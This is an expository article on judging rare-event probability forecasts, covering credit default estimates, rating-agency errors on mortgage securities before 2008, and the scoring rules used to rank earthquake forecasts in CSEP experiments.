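| Average of 1%, weak | 1, 99 | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| Average of 1%, strong | 10, 990 | 0.56% | 0.87% |

The Jeffreys and uniform priors are both common choices for people who want to assume little, yet with no defaults, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimate half as large. The prior hardly matters when there are many borrowers and some defaults. Casellina and colleagues repeated their simulations with a test based on the Jeffreys prior, and it rejected PDs exactly as often as the binomial test did.

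When defaults are correlated, the record contains less information, so the prior matters more. Unlike an upper bound, the Bayesian approach produces a probability that a forecaster can honestly state, and it makes the assumptions behind that probability explicit. But two people with different priors can reasonably derive default probabilities that differ by a factor of ten from the same default-free record.

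#### What the record says about rival forecasts

A record without defaults always favours the forecaster who gave the lower PD, just as Anna beat Ben whenever nothing happened. Suppose one forecaster gave the 800 borrowers a PD of 0.05 percent and another gave them 0.30 percent. If defaults are independent, a year without defaults favours the lower forecast by 7.4 to 1. With an asset correlation of 0.12, the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1, which is weak evidence. A forecaster who gave a PD of zero would score better than both.

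#### What regulators accept

Regulators let a bank estimate default probabilities before it has enough defaults for a statistical test. Basel II requires at least five years of data, and cautious estimates when data are scarce. It also lets banks match their grades to those of a rating agency and use the agency's default rates. For specialised lending, such as loans to finance a single project, a bank can place loans in categories set by the regulator. Pluto and Tasche proposed their method as an alternative that banks could use instead of these categories if the supervisor agreed.

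A bank can also build a "shadow rating", a model designed to reproduce an agency's ratings, and apply it to borrowers the agency hasn't rated. The Basel working paper notes that the quality of the agency's ratings can carry over to such a model if the two sets of borrowers are similar. All of these approaches make up for missing default data with assumptions or someone else's record, and those need testing too.

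### Backtesting the rating agencies

Rating agencies are harder to backtest than banks because their grades don't stand for particular PDs, so there is no predicted default rate to use in a binomial test. Their default studies instead group issuers by their grade at the start of a period and report what share of each group later defaulted. Readers can check only whether issuers with lower grades defaulted more often.

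EU and US rules for rating agencies don't specify what default rate each grade should have. The EU's regulation requires agencies to validate their methods against historical experience, including by backtesting. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires registered agencies to publish how many of their ratings in each grade changed or ended in default over one, three and ten years.

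The Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area, does set such a standard. It lends to banks against collateral, so it needs to know that the collateral is safe. Casellina and colleagues note that every year it backtests each credit assessment system it accepts. It compares default rates with benchmark one-year PDs of 0.10 percent for the two best credit quality steps and 0.40 percent for the next.

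At such low rates, one year of data is weak evidence of whether a PD is accurate, even with many issuers. If 500 independent issuers each have a PD of 0.10 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that none defaults. A binomial test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would fail the system only if three or more defaulted. If the true PD were three times as high, at 0.30 percent, the system would still pass about 81 percent of the time. Correlation between the issuers would make the result even less informative.

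## Ratings of mortgage-backed securities before 2008

The rating agencies made their most costly errors on securities backed by American home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, reported that Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those it rated AAA in 2006.

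Ratings of mortgage-backed securities are easier to judge as forecasts than ratings of companies, because the agencies used models that calculate probabilities. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports the historical default rates that Fitch, the third large agency, put into its model. A AAA corporate bond had a 0.19 percent chance of default over ten years, or about 0.02 percent a year.

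### How risky loans become AAA securities

A bank can pool loans and sell claims on the pool, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche takes losses only after the tranches below it have lost everything. A mortgage-backed security is a claim on a pool of home loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) works the same way with a pool of bonds, loans or other securities.

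Coval and colleagues start with two bonds that each pay $1 and each have a 10 percent chance of default. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If p is each bond's chance of default and r is the correlation between the two defaults, the senior claim fails with probability

p² + r p(1 − p).

The senior claim's chance of failure is 1 percent when the correlation r is 0, 2.8 percent when r is 0.2, and 10 percent when r is 1. Each bond's risk is the same in all three cases. The two claims' chances of failure always add up to 20 percent, so a higher correlation only moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one.

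Pooling more bonds lets the bank sell a larger share of the claims as safe. With three independent bonds, the claims fail with probabilities of 27.1, 2.8 and 0.1 percent, so two of the three claims are safer than the underlying bonds.

For a more realistic case, take a very large pool of loans that each have a 5 percent chance of default within five years. A default costs half the loan, and the senior tranche loses money only once the pool has lost 12 percent of its value. More than 24 percent of the loans must therefore default. In the one-factor model that bank supervisors use, with asset correlation ρ, the chance of this is

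Φ((Φ⁻¹(0.05) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(0.24)) / √ρ).

The table also gives the chance of a loss for a middle tranche, which absorbs losses between 6 and 12 percent of the pool.

| Asset correlation | Average loan default rate | Middle tranche loses | Senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 4.7% | 0.10% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 11.3% | 2.7% |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss on the senior tranche more than a thousand times as likely. At 0.10, the tranche is about as risky as Fitch's AAA corporate bonds, and at 0.20 it is closer to a bond rated A−. An error in the default rate also has a large effect. At a correlation of 0.10, a default rate of 10 percent instead of 5 raises the senior tranche's risk of loss from 0.10 to 2.7 percent.

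Coval and colleagues simulated a pool of 100 bonds with the same default rate, recoveries and tranches. The senior tranche, 88 percent of the pool, received a AAA rating although the bonds themselves would have been rated below investment grade. They describe the correlation between the bonds as 0.20, but their results imply a much lower one. They report a 97.52 percent chance that the junior tranche loses money and a 2.07 percent chance that the middle one does. An asset correlation of 0.04, which is 0.20 squared, reproduces both figures almost exactly. Their main argument still holds, but the AAA rating in their example depends on a lower correlation than a reader would assume.

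Bankers also pooled the middle tranches of many CDOs and cut that pool into tranches again, creating a "CDO-squared". In the simulation, the middle tranche of a CDO-squared earned a AAA rating. When the bonds' default rate rose from 5 to 7.5 percent, the tranche's rating fell to the BBB range, and at 10 percent the tranche lost half its expected payoff. Even these results assume that defaults in different pools are unrelated, which would not hold in a nationwide housing slump. CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities usually had this double structure, because the securities in the pool were themselves tranches. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, securities of this general kind backed 2.6 percent of CDOs by value in 1998 and 55 percent in 2006.

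### Downgrades, losses and defaults

A default is a failure to make a promised payment. An impairment is a loss of interest or principal, which may build up over years. A downgrade means only that the agency has changed its forecast. Accounts of the crisis often confuse the three, although the figures for them differ greatly.

Heitfield (2017) reports that S&P had downgraded $660 billion out of $2.5 trillion in structured securities by 2009. According to Coval and colleagues, Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the AAA tranches of CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt in 2007. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 such tranches that year, and 27 of them fell below investment grade.

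The agencies downgraded far more securities than had missed a payment at the time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes eight mortgage-backed CDOs managed by a firm called Maxim. Two defaulted on interest payments, including payments on bonds originally rated AAA. The other six did not default, but they and all their AAA tranches were downgraded to junk. The number of failures is therefore eight if downgrades count and two if only defaults do.

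Mortgage-backed securities eventually lost less than their downgrades suggested. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracked securities issued up to 2008 without a government guarantee. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, and the AAA securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had done particularly well. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* puts losses on the whole market, including the lower grades, at less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 percent of its value before the crisis.

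Market prices had implied far more defaults. Heitfield notes that AAA securities issued in 2007 were trading at half their face value by mid-2008. But prices also reflect forced sales and investors' fear of further losses, so they are a poor estimate of the default rate.

An average loss of 2.3 percent is about twelve times Fitch's ten-year default rate for AAA bonds. If no security can lose more than its full value, at least 2.3 percent of the securities by value must have lost money. The gap in default rates was probably larger than twelvefold, since most securities that default still pay back something.

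These figures also leave out the CDOs, which did much worse. The Commission calls them some of the most ill-fated assets of the crisis and says the greatest losses fell on the banks that arranged them, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on insurers such as AIG. Those firms had kept or guaranteed the tranches that looked safest, which suggests that many people who built the securities believed the ratings.

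### Why earlier backtests gave no warning

The agencies had been grading companies for about a century, and investors assumed that a AAA mortgage security was as safe as a AAA company. But a track record carries over to a new class of events only if success depends on the same skills. Rating a senior tranche depends mainly on judging how many loans will fail together. The agencies' corporate ratings had never tested that skill, because an analyst can rate a company without considering how its default relates to anyone else's.

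The two kinds of security also fail for different reasons. Companies often default because of their own bad luck or bad management. Pooling thousands of loans averages out individual bad luck, which leaves the senior tranche exposed almost entirely to the state of the economy. Coval and colleagues call such tranches "economic catastrophe bonds". Even if a company and a senior tranche have the same chance of default and both are rated accurately, a holder of many senior tranches could lose on all of them at once.

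Corporate ratings held up much better in the same recession. S&P's annual default studies list no default in 2008 or 2009 by a company rated AAA at the start of the year. But Lehman Brothers still had an A rating when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. The lack of AAA defaults is also weak evidence, because few corporate issues had that rating. Coval and colleagues cite Fitch's estimate that fewer than 1 percent did, compared with about 60 percent of structured products.

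The record for mortgage securities was short and came from good years. Lenders made $96.8 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. Over that decade, borrowers took on more debt relative to the value of their homes, and lenders asked for less proof of income. Most of the available data therefore came from safer borrowers than those whose loans backed the newest securities.

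Rising house prices also hid the risk. A borrower who couldn't keep up with his payments could sell the house or refinance, so the loan never appeared in the data as a default. Scott Simon, who ran mortgage investments at the asset manager Pimco, told a conference in 2005 that the agencies' models were "all insanely screwed up" for this reason, according to Financial Advisor's *Concealed Danger*.

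The problem could easily have gone unnoticed even with a long record. In the example with a 5 percent default rate, suppose the agency assumes an asset correlation of 0.05 and the true value is 0.20. In a typical five-year period, 3.3 percent of the loans would then default, compared with 4.6 percent if the agency were right. The higher correlation concentrates defaults in rare slumps, so a typical period looks better than the agency expected. The senior tranche would lose nothing in 98.8 percent of five-year periods, and the chance of no senior loss in ten independent periods, or fifty years, is 89 percent.

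### Competing explanations for the errors

#### Fragile estimates

Coval and colleagues blame the structure of the securities, which turned small errors about loans into large errors about tranches. They also say the agencies were far too sure of their estimates. The example above supports both points. Someone who gives a 90 percent chance to an asset correlation of 0.05 and a 10 percent chance to 0.20 should put the senior tranche's risk at 0.12 percent, which is slightly too high for AAA. Agencies that allowed for such doubt would therefore have withheld many top ratings without having to predict a crisis.

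In March 2007, Fitch analysts spoke by telephone with an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors. According to a later account by the firm's chief executive, the analysts said their model assumed that house prices would rise steadily, as they had for the previous fifty years. They expected the model to break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period, and thought the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is one side's account of the conversation, but it is unusually direct evidence because the call took place before most of the losses.

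#### Adjustments beyond the model

Faulty models can't fully explain the ratings if the agencies didn't follow them. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of a leading agency's main model. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than the model's output supported. The average difference was 12.1 percent in the working-paper version. If the model's output supported a AAA rating for 75 percent of a pool, an increase of that size would raise the share to 84 percent and shrink the cushion below it from 25 percent of the pool to 16 percent.

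Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the likely factors, though an agency may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as knowledge of the CDO's manager. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Downgrades are not an independent measure of failure, because the agencies decide on them. Still, it is hard to see why an agency would later downgrade those CDOs more severely if its adjustments had been sound.

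The model's output could be more accurate than the actual ratings, as the working paper reports, and still be much too optimistic.

#### Who paid for the ratings

Companies that issue securities pay the agencies to rate them and can take their business to another agency. Senator Carl Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three largest agencies' combined revenue had risen from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. By 2006, Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured products and 32 percent from corporate bonds.

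A conflict of interest doesn't prove that ratings were affected. In 2005, a committee of central banks concluded that such conflicts were unlikely to be materially different for structured products than for ordinary bonds, and that agencies had a reputation to protect. Better evidence comes from how the agencies responded to each other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares CDOs rated by S&P and Moody's and finds that the two agencies often disagreed considerably about default correlations, and even about collateral quality, but typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to approve a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported.

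Investors paid extra for mortgage-backed tranches with two AAA ratings, but these tranches defaulted more often than those with only one. When defaults are scarce, bank supervisors rely on benchmarking, which compares one forecaster's estimates with another's. This method fails if one forecaster changes her estimate to match the other's.

#### A fall in house prices without precedent

The agencies argue that nobody could have learned the effects of a nationwide fall in house prices from data that contained none. They also point out that they had warned investors. The US Senate's report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes testimony by Moody's chief executive that the agency had published warnings since July 2003 and had adjusted its assumptions. In September 2005, S&P published its own report, "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?"

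The warnings weaken the defence. An agency that saw a growing danger should have raised its default probabilities substantially, but both agencies kept issuing AAA ratings in large numbers.

The lack of a precedent doesn't justify a tiny probability. Fifty years without a nationwide fall in house prices are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of up to 5.8 percent a year, even if the years are independent. A AAA rating implies a chance of default of about 0.02 percent a year. If the chance of a fall were 5.8 percent, an agency could justify that rating only for a tranche with less than a 1 in 290 chance of failing when prices fell, and nobody had data to support such a claim.

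All four explanations may be partly right. The agencies could not estimate the correlation precisely from the data, and their fees gave them a reason to resolve the uncertainty in the issuer's favour. Griffin and Tang's comparison is the strongest evidence that judgement made the ratings worse, but no study discussed here measures how much of the total error came from each cause.

### What one crisis can prove

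Suppose an agency gives each of 1,000 securities a 0.19 percent chance of default, and 100 of them default. If the defaults were independent, that many would almost prove the agency wrong. But if one housing slump caused all 100, the effective sample size is closer to one, so the defaults are much weaker evidence against the agency's estimate.

A single crisis can still be evidence against a stated probability of default. If every security has a probability p of default, the probability that a share g or more of them default can't exceed p/g, however correlated the defaults are. Otherwise, the expected default rate would be higher than p. With p at 0.19 percent, the probability that at least a tenth of the securities default is at most 1.9 percent, and the probability that at least half default is at most 0.38 percent.

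The same reasoning applies to losses. If the AAA mortgage securities had an expected loss of no more than 0.19 percent, the chance of an average loss of 2.3 percent or more was at most 8 percent. This limit allows for the worst possible dependence among the securities' losses, and a specific model would probably give a lower figure. But the case against these AAA ratings, based on losses alone, is weaker than their reputation suggests. The case against the AAA ratings of CDOs would be much stronger if a large share of those tranches defaulted.

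Downgrades can also serve as evidence when treated as revised forecasts. An honest forecaster shouldn't expect her probability to rise, so the chance that it ever rises from p to q is at most p/q. In Fitch's table, the safest junk bonds have a ten-year default probability of 10.18 percent, so on average no more than about 1.9 percent of AAA securities should ever fall to junk. The limit for losing the AAA grade at all is much higher, at 33 percent, because the next grade down has a default probability of only 0.57 percent.

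The Commission's figure of 83 percent covers downgrades of any size. If the downgrades had a common cause, the chance that so many securities would lose their AAA grade could have been as high as 40 percent even if the original ratings were right. The Senate's report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that Moody's and S&P had cut many AAA ratings to junk by 2010, which is much stronger evidence against the original ratings. Such limits are approximate, because a new rating covers a period that starts later and agencies don't revise their grades continuously.

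We can learn much less from the crisis about what the right probability was. If all the securities in a class survive or default together, a default favors a forecaster who said 2 percent over one who said 0.19 percent by odds of about 10 to 1. It favors a forecaster who said 20 percent over the one who said 2 percent by a further 10 to 1, although 2 percent may have been correct. People also study these ratings because they failed, which creates a selection effect. If agencies had rated twenty unrelated classes of securities, each with a 0.38 percent chance of such a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse would have been about 7 percent.

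Comparing CDOs that went through the same crisis avoids some of these problems. The slump hit CDOs with large and small adjustments alike, so it can't by itself explain why those with large adjustments did worse. The correlation assumptions are harder to test, because an ordinary scoring rule applied to one security at a time uses only that security's probability of default. Two agencies that gave every tranche 0.19 percent would receive the same score even if one thought defaults were independent and the other expected them all to happen together. To tell them apart, we would need each agency's probability that, say, more than a tenth of its AAA securities would default in the same five years.

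## Ranking earthquake forecasts when almost every cell stays empty

Seismologists test their forecasts under stricter conditions than the rating agencies faced. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of researchers, runs prospective experiments, in which modellers submit their models before the earthquakes happen, so nobody can adjust a model to fit the outcomes.

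The organisers divide a region into cells, typically spanning 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude, or about 10 kilometres across. For each cell, a model gives the expected number λ of earthquakes above a certain magnitude over a period that may be a day or several years. If the earthquake count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, the chance of at least one earthquake is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small.

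Nearly all earthquake forecasts are for cells where no earthquake then occurs. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, analysed weekly forecasts for 8,993 cells in Italy, issued every day from 2005 to 2020. That makes 49.6 million forecasts per model, but only about 260 distinct earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more to score them against. The data count 1,834 because the forecast weeks overlap, so most earthquakes are counted seven times.

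### The parimutuel gambling score

CSEP had to compare models of different kinds. Some gave probabilities and others only gave alarms, and some covered only part of a region. The parimutuel gambling score, which Zhuang proposed in 2010 and Zechar and Zhuang extended in 2014, treats the models as gamblers. In each cell, every gambler stakes one unit, putting a share p on an earthquake and 1 − p on no earthquake. Those who bet on the actual outcome divide the whole pool in proportion to their bets. If p̄ is the average forecast, gambler i's net reward is

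- pᵢ/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake;
- (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there isn't.

Higher scores are better, and the rewards in each cell add up to zero. A model that doesn't cover a cell doesn't bet there.

Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper when three or more models play. If the true probability is p\*, gambler i's expected reward is

(pᵢ − p̄)(p\* − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

When the average forecast is too high, the second bracket is negative, so a model has a positive expected reward only if its forecast is below the average. A forecast below the true probability can then have a higher expected reward than a correct one. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 percent and three models give forecasts of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 percent. Their expected rewards are 0.0010, 0.0005 and −0.0015, so the model that rules out an earthquake has twice the expected reward of the one that is exactly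 right.

A larger pool makes the problem worse. Suppose one model forecasts the true probability of 0.1 percent. A new model joins the pool, and the other models' forecasts, including the correct one, average 0.05 percent. With three models in total, the new model has a higher expected reward than the correct one if it forecasts anything between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. With 20 models, that range extends to 1.05 percent.

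The score is proper when only two models play against each other. The first model's expected reward is then

((p₂ − p\*)² − (p₁ − p\*)²) / (4p̄(1 − p̄)),

which is positive if its forecast is closer to the truth in percentage points. In any single cell, the expected winner is the same as under the Brier score.

Evaluators can still misuse this version by having each model play against a common reference model and then ranking the models by their winnings. Serafini and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that did so. The numerator of a model's expected winnings is largest when the model forecasts the true probability, but the denominator shrinks as the forecast falls, which inflates the winnings of low forecasts. If the true probability is 0.1 percent and the reference model forecasts 0.4 percent, a model that forecasts 0.1 percent expects to win 0.00090, while a model that forecasts zero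 expects to win 0.00100. Reference models in seismology are often deliberately simple, so they could easily be wrong by this much.

Models that cover different cells are also scored against different opponents, so their total winnings are hard to compare. Serafini and colleagues suggest comparing average Brier scores instead, even for two models with no cells in common. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that covers only quiet areas will have a low Brier score even if it has no skill.

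### Naming a winner only when the data allow it

A forecast can score higher in a single experiment by chance, so Serafini and colleagues call one forecast better only if a 95 percent confidence interval for the expected score difference excludes zero.

They start with a simple case in which every cell has the same true probability and each model gives the same forecast everywhere. Let Δ₀ be the difference between two models' scores in an empty cell and Δ₁ the difference in an active cell, one with an earthquake. If m of N cells are active, the average difference is

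Δ₀ + (m/N)(Δ₁ − Δ₀).

Of the observed data, only the number of active cells affects the score difference. The evaluator uses exact binomial probabilities to calculate a confidence interval for the true probability that a cell is active, because the usual normal approximation is unreliable for rare events. Substituting the two ends of this interval for m/N in the formula gives the interval for the score difference.

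The paper's main example compares two models across 10,000 cells. The high model assigns each cell a 0.1 percent chance of being active, and the low model assigns a third of that. The two would score equally at 6.7 active cells under the Brier score and 6.1 under the logarithmic score. However, the evaluator prefers the low model only if at most one cell is active, and the high model only if at least 13 are active under the Brier score or 12 under the logarithmic score. With any number in between, the evaluator has no preference.

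The table shows how often, in percent, the evaluator picks the correct model. The last column shows how often the gambling score picks the low model when the high model is correct, if both are scored against a reference model that forecasts 0.5 percent. The figures for 10,000 cells come from the paper, and the other rows are calculated by the same method.

| Cells | High correct: Brier | High correct: logarithmic | Low correct: Brier | Low correct: logarithmic | Wrong choice: gambling |
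|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 36 | 53 | 50 | 35 | 56 |

With both proper scores, the evaluator almost never picks the wrong model, but usually can't choose between the two models. This is discouraging because one model is exactly right and the other is wrong by a factor of three. With 5,000 cells, the low model can't win even if every cell stays empty, because the confidence interval would still reach 0.074 percent, above the tie point of 0.067 percent.

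Neither proper score is better in general at finding the right model. The logarithmic score has the lower tie point of the two, so with 20,000 cells it is more likely to pick the high model when that model is correct, but less likely to pick the low model when the low model is correct. The gambling score's tie point is 0.16 percent, above both forecasts, so when the high model is correct, more data makes this score more likely to pick the low one.

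Serafini and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, in which the truth was a real five-year forecast for Italy with a different probability in each of 8,993 cells. They compared this forecast with versions of it multiplied by a constant. The exact method no longer works here, so they used a normal approximation. For the logarithmic and gambling scores, the 95 percent intervals contained the true difference between 88 and 96 percent of the time. They advise against the approximation for the Brier score, because its differences were not normally distributed.

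### A forecast of zero

A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. Serafini and colleagues use a true probability of 0.1 percent, comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. At that probability, a forecast of 0.3 percent has an expected excess penalty of 0.000004, compared with 0.000001 for a forecast of zero.

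The same thing happens on an actual record. If m of N cells are active, a model that always says zero has a total Brier penalty of m. A model that says x everywhere has a total of

m(1 − x)² + (N − m)x² = m − 2mx + Nx²,

which is lower only if m is more than half the Nx active cells it predicted. A model that expects 30 active cells out of 10,000 therefore loses to "never" if there are 14 or fewer. Under the logarithmic score, a single earthquake gives "never" an infinite penalty. With 10,000 independent cells and a true probability of 0.1 percent, there is only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one.

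Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. Brehmer and colleagues also favour heavy penalties for forecasts that are too low, because people would take precautions against a damaging earthquake even when its probability is very small. They recommend the Poisson score, a version of the logarithmic score for expected counts. If a model expects x earthquakes and y happen, its penalty is x − y ln x. The Poisson score weights each threshold θ for taking precautions by 1/θ, so low thresholds count most, while squared error weights all thresholds equally.

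Under the Poisson score, as under the logarithmic score, a few earthquakes in unlikely places can decide the comparison. An earthquake adds 16.1 to a model's Poisson score if the model forecast 0.0000001 earthquakes in that cell, and 11.5 if it forecast 0.00001. Even a long record may not show which of these two rates was more accurate. In the Italian data, no earthquakes occurred in cells where LM, one of the best models, forecast fewer than about 0.0000033.

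One remedy is to keep forecasts away from zero. A modeller who raises 1,000 cells from 0.0000001 to 0.00001 adds about 0.01 to her penalty in each period without an earthquake there, but lowers it by 4.6 if one strikes. The change improves her expected score if the true rate is above about 2 per million in each cell. She can do this honestly if she doubts her model's smallest numbers. But if the evaluator builds the floor into the scoring formula instead, the score becomes improper, as it did in *AlphaBet*.

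Averaging several models also limits the penalty when an earthquake occurs. If a model has a third of the weight in an average, the average forecast can't be less than a third of that model's forecast. An earthquake then adds at most ln 3, or about 1.1, more to the average's score than to that model's. In the Italian comparison, where lower scores are better, LM, FCM and LG are single models, and SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of the three.

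| Model | Poisson score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

The two scores differ only in how they order the top two models. Each of the five models is best at some threshold, and LM is best at high thresholds, which squared error emphasises. But the difference between LRWA and LM under the Poisson score is not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.12), so the change in first place is weak evidence that the choice of rule matters much here.

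### Aftershocks and the Poisson assumption

One earthquake makes others nearby more likely, much as a recession makes borrowers default together. The traditional CSEP tests instead assume that earthquakes are independent and that the number in each cell follows a Poisson distribution.

*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) lists the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in CSEP's California region from 2011 to 2020. Three clusters account for 17 of them: three earthquakes struck within 2 kilometres of each other on one day in 2016, seven struck around Ridgecrest within three days in 2019, and seven struck within about 30 kilometres of each other in 2020.

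If the expected number of earthquakes in a cell is 0.01 over ten years, the Poisson distribution gives about a 1 in 6 million chance of three or more. Aftershocks could make that chance far higher for the same expected number. Brehmer and colleagues point out that a model can therefore fail a Poisson-based test even if all its expected numbers are right, and that a model that passes can be worse than one that fails. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) notes that earthquake counts have a power-law tail, so very large counts are much more common than under a Poisson distribution. Most evaluation methods don't account for this.

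The Poisson score rewards forecasting the true expected number of earthquakes even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution. If that number is μ, a model that forecasts x has an expected penalty of x − μ ln x, which is lowest at x = μ. The Poisson assumption causes trouble when evaluators use it to decide how large a difference in scores could arise by chance.

Bayona and colleagues counted each cell only as active or empty, so three earthquakes in the same cell counted once. This made the results much less sensitive to clusters, but most models still failed to describe where earthquakes occurred. None of the 22 models they tested was significantly better than the benchmark, a smoothed map of past earthquakes that included many small ones. Sixteen of the models were hybrids that combined the benchmark with other models, and some of these hybrids had significantly outperformed it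 on the earlier data used to fit them.

Active cells can still depend on each other, because aftershocks spread into neighbouring cells. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals don't account for this, and suggest the Diebold–Mariano test. Brehmer and colleagues apply this test to the daily score differences between two models, summed over the whole map. The test divides the average daily difference by an estimate of its uncertainty that allows for correlation between days. They recommend it as a replacement for CSEP's T-test, which estimates this uncertainty incorrectly.

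The test allowed for correlation over six days, the overlap between weekly forecasts, but aftershocks can continue for much longer. It gave the right rate of false alarms on two artificial models that swapped forecasts at random each day. But random swaps remove any correlation between one day's score difference and the next, so this check can't show whether six days is enough. A few long sequences can have a large effect on the ranking. LG, the worst of the five Italian models, did well in quiet periods but worst during the 2009 and 2016 sequences in central Italy.

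### Rankings that go in circles

Serafini and colleagues mention that pairwise tests can rank model A above B, B above C, and C above A. This can happen if the standard of comparison changes from pair to pair, but not if every model gets an average Brier or logarithmic score on the same cells, because each model then has a single number.

The gambling score was meant to overcome the problems of earlier tests, but its two-player version can also rank models in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This can happen even when the models' forecasts differ in only three cells, each of which has an earthquake.

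| Cell | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |

Against B, A gains 0.818 in cell 1, loses 0.980 in cell 2 and gains 0.818 in cell 3, for a total of 0.656. B beats C by the same amount, and C beats A. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, all three models tie, because each gave the same three probabilities to the earthquakes, in a different order.

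Significance tests can produce a milder inconsistency even with a single proper score. In the Italian data, LRWA is not significantly better than LM, and LM is not significantly better than FCM, but LRWA is significantly better than FCM. An evaluator who treats "no significant difference" as "equally good" would have to conclude that LRWA is both equal to FCM and better than it.

### What the longest experiments found

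Two long experiments suggest that some rankings can be fairly reliable. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, used several scores together and found that the rankings were stable over time. The best models used fault information and more than a century of earthquake records. They conclude that ten years in Italy may be enough to separate good models from poor ones, although no model described the clustering of earthquakes adequately. However, a cumulative ranking can also remain stable because one early burst of earthquakes dominates it.

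In California, CSEP ran 27 models automatically between 2007 and 2018, producing more than 50,000 next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, a 2026 preprint, compares these forecasts with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with their locations and 95 percent with their magnitudes. Agreement on magnitudes is a weak test of forecasting skill, because a model can get the mix of sizes right without predicting when or where earthquakes will happen.

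There is much less data for larger earthquakes. In the preprint's supplementary material, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compare models for magnitude 4.95 and above over two periods, one with seven earthquakes and the other with six. They report that the models' gains over the benchmark fluctuated dramatically at the start of each period. Even for the smaller magnitude, the 560 earthquakes in their six main comparison periods fell in only 323 active cells.

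The preprint also reports that newer models, and those fitted to smaller earthquakes, performed best. The second finding needs checking, because the supplement describes the gains from using smaller earthquakes as insignificant but lists p-values below 0.05, which would normally make them significant. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) have made the forecasts public in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, so anyone can now check such claims and rescore the forecasts under a different rule.

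### Judging forecasters only by disasters

The public usually judges forecasts after a disaster. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, Italian prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public, and a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter in 2012. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's reduced two-year sentence.

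*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to show what goes wrong when people evaluate only the forecasts made before extreme events. If they score only the cells where earthquakes occurred, a model gets the best possible score by giving every cell a 100 percent chance of an earthquake, because all its false alarms are in unscored cells.

Giving disasters extra weight, instead of ignoring everything else, causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an active cell counts W times as much as an empty one under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then does best by stating

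Wp / (Wp + 1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster believes a cell has a 0.1 percent chance of an earthquake, and the logarithmic score is multiplied by 1,000 in cells where one occurs. She maximizes her expected score by reporting about 50 percent, so the weighted score is improper even though the logarithmic score is proper.

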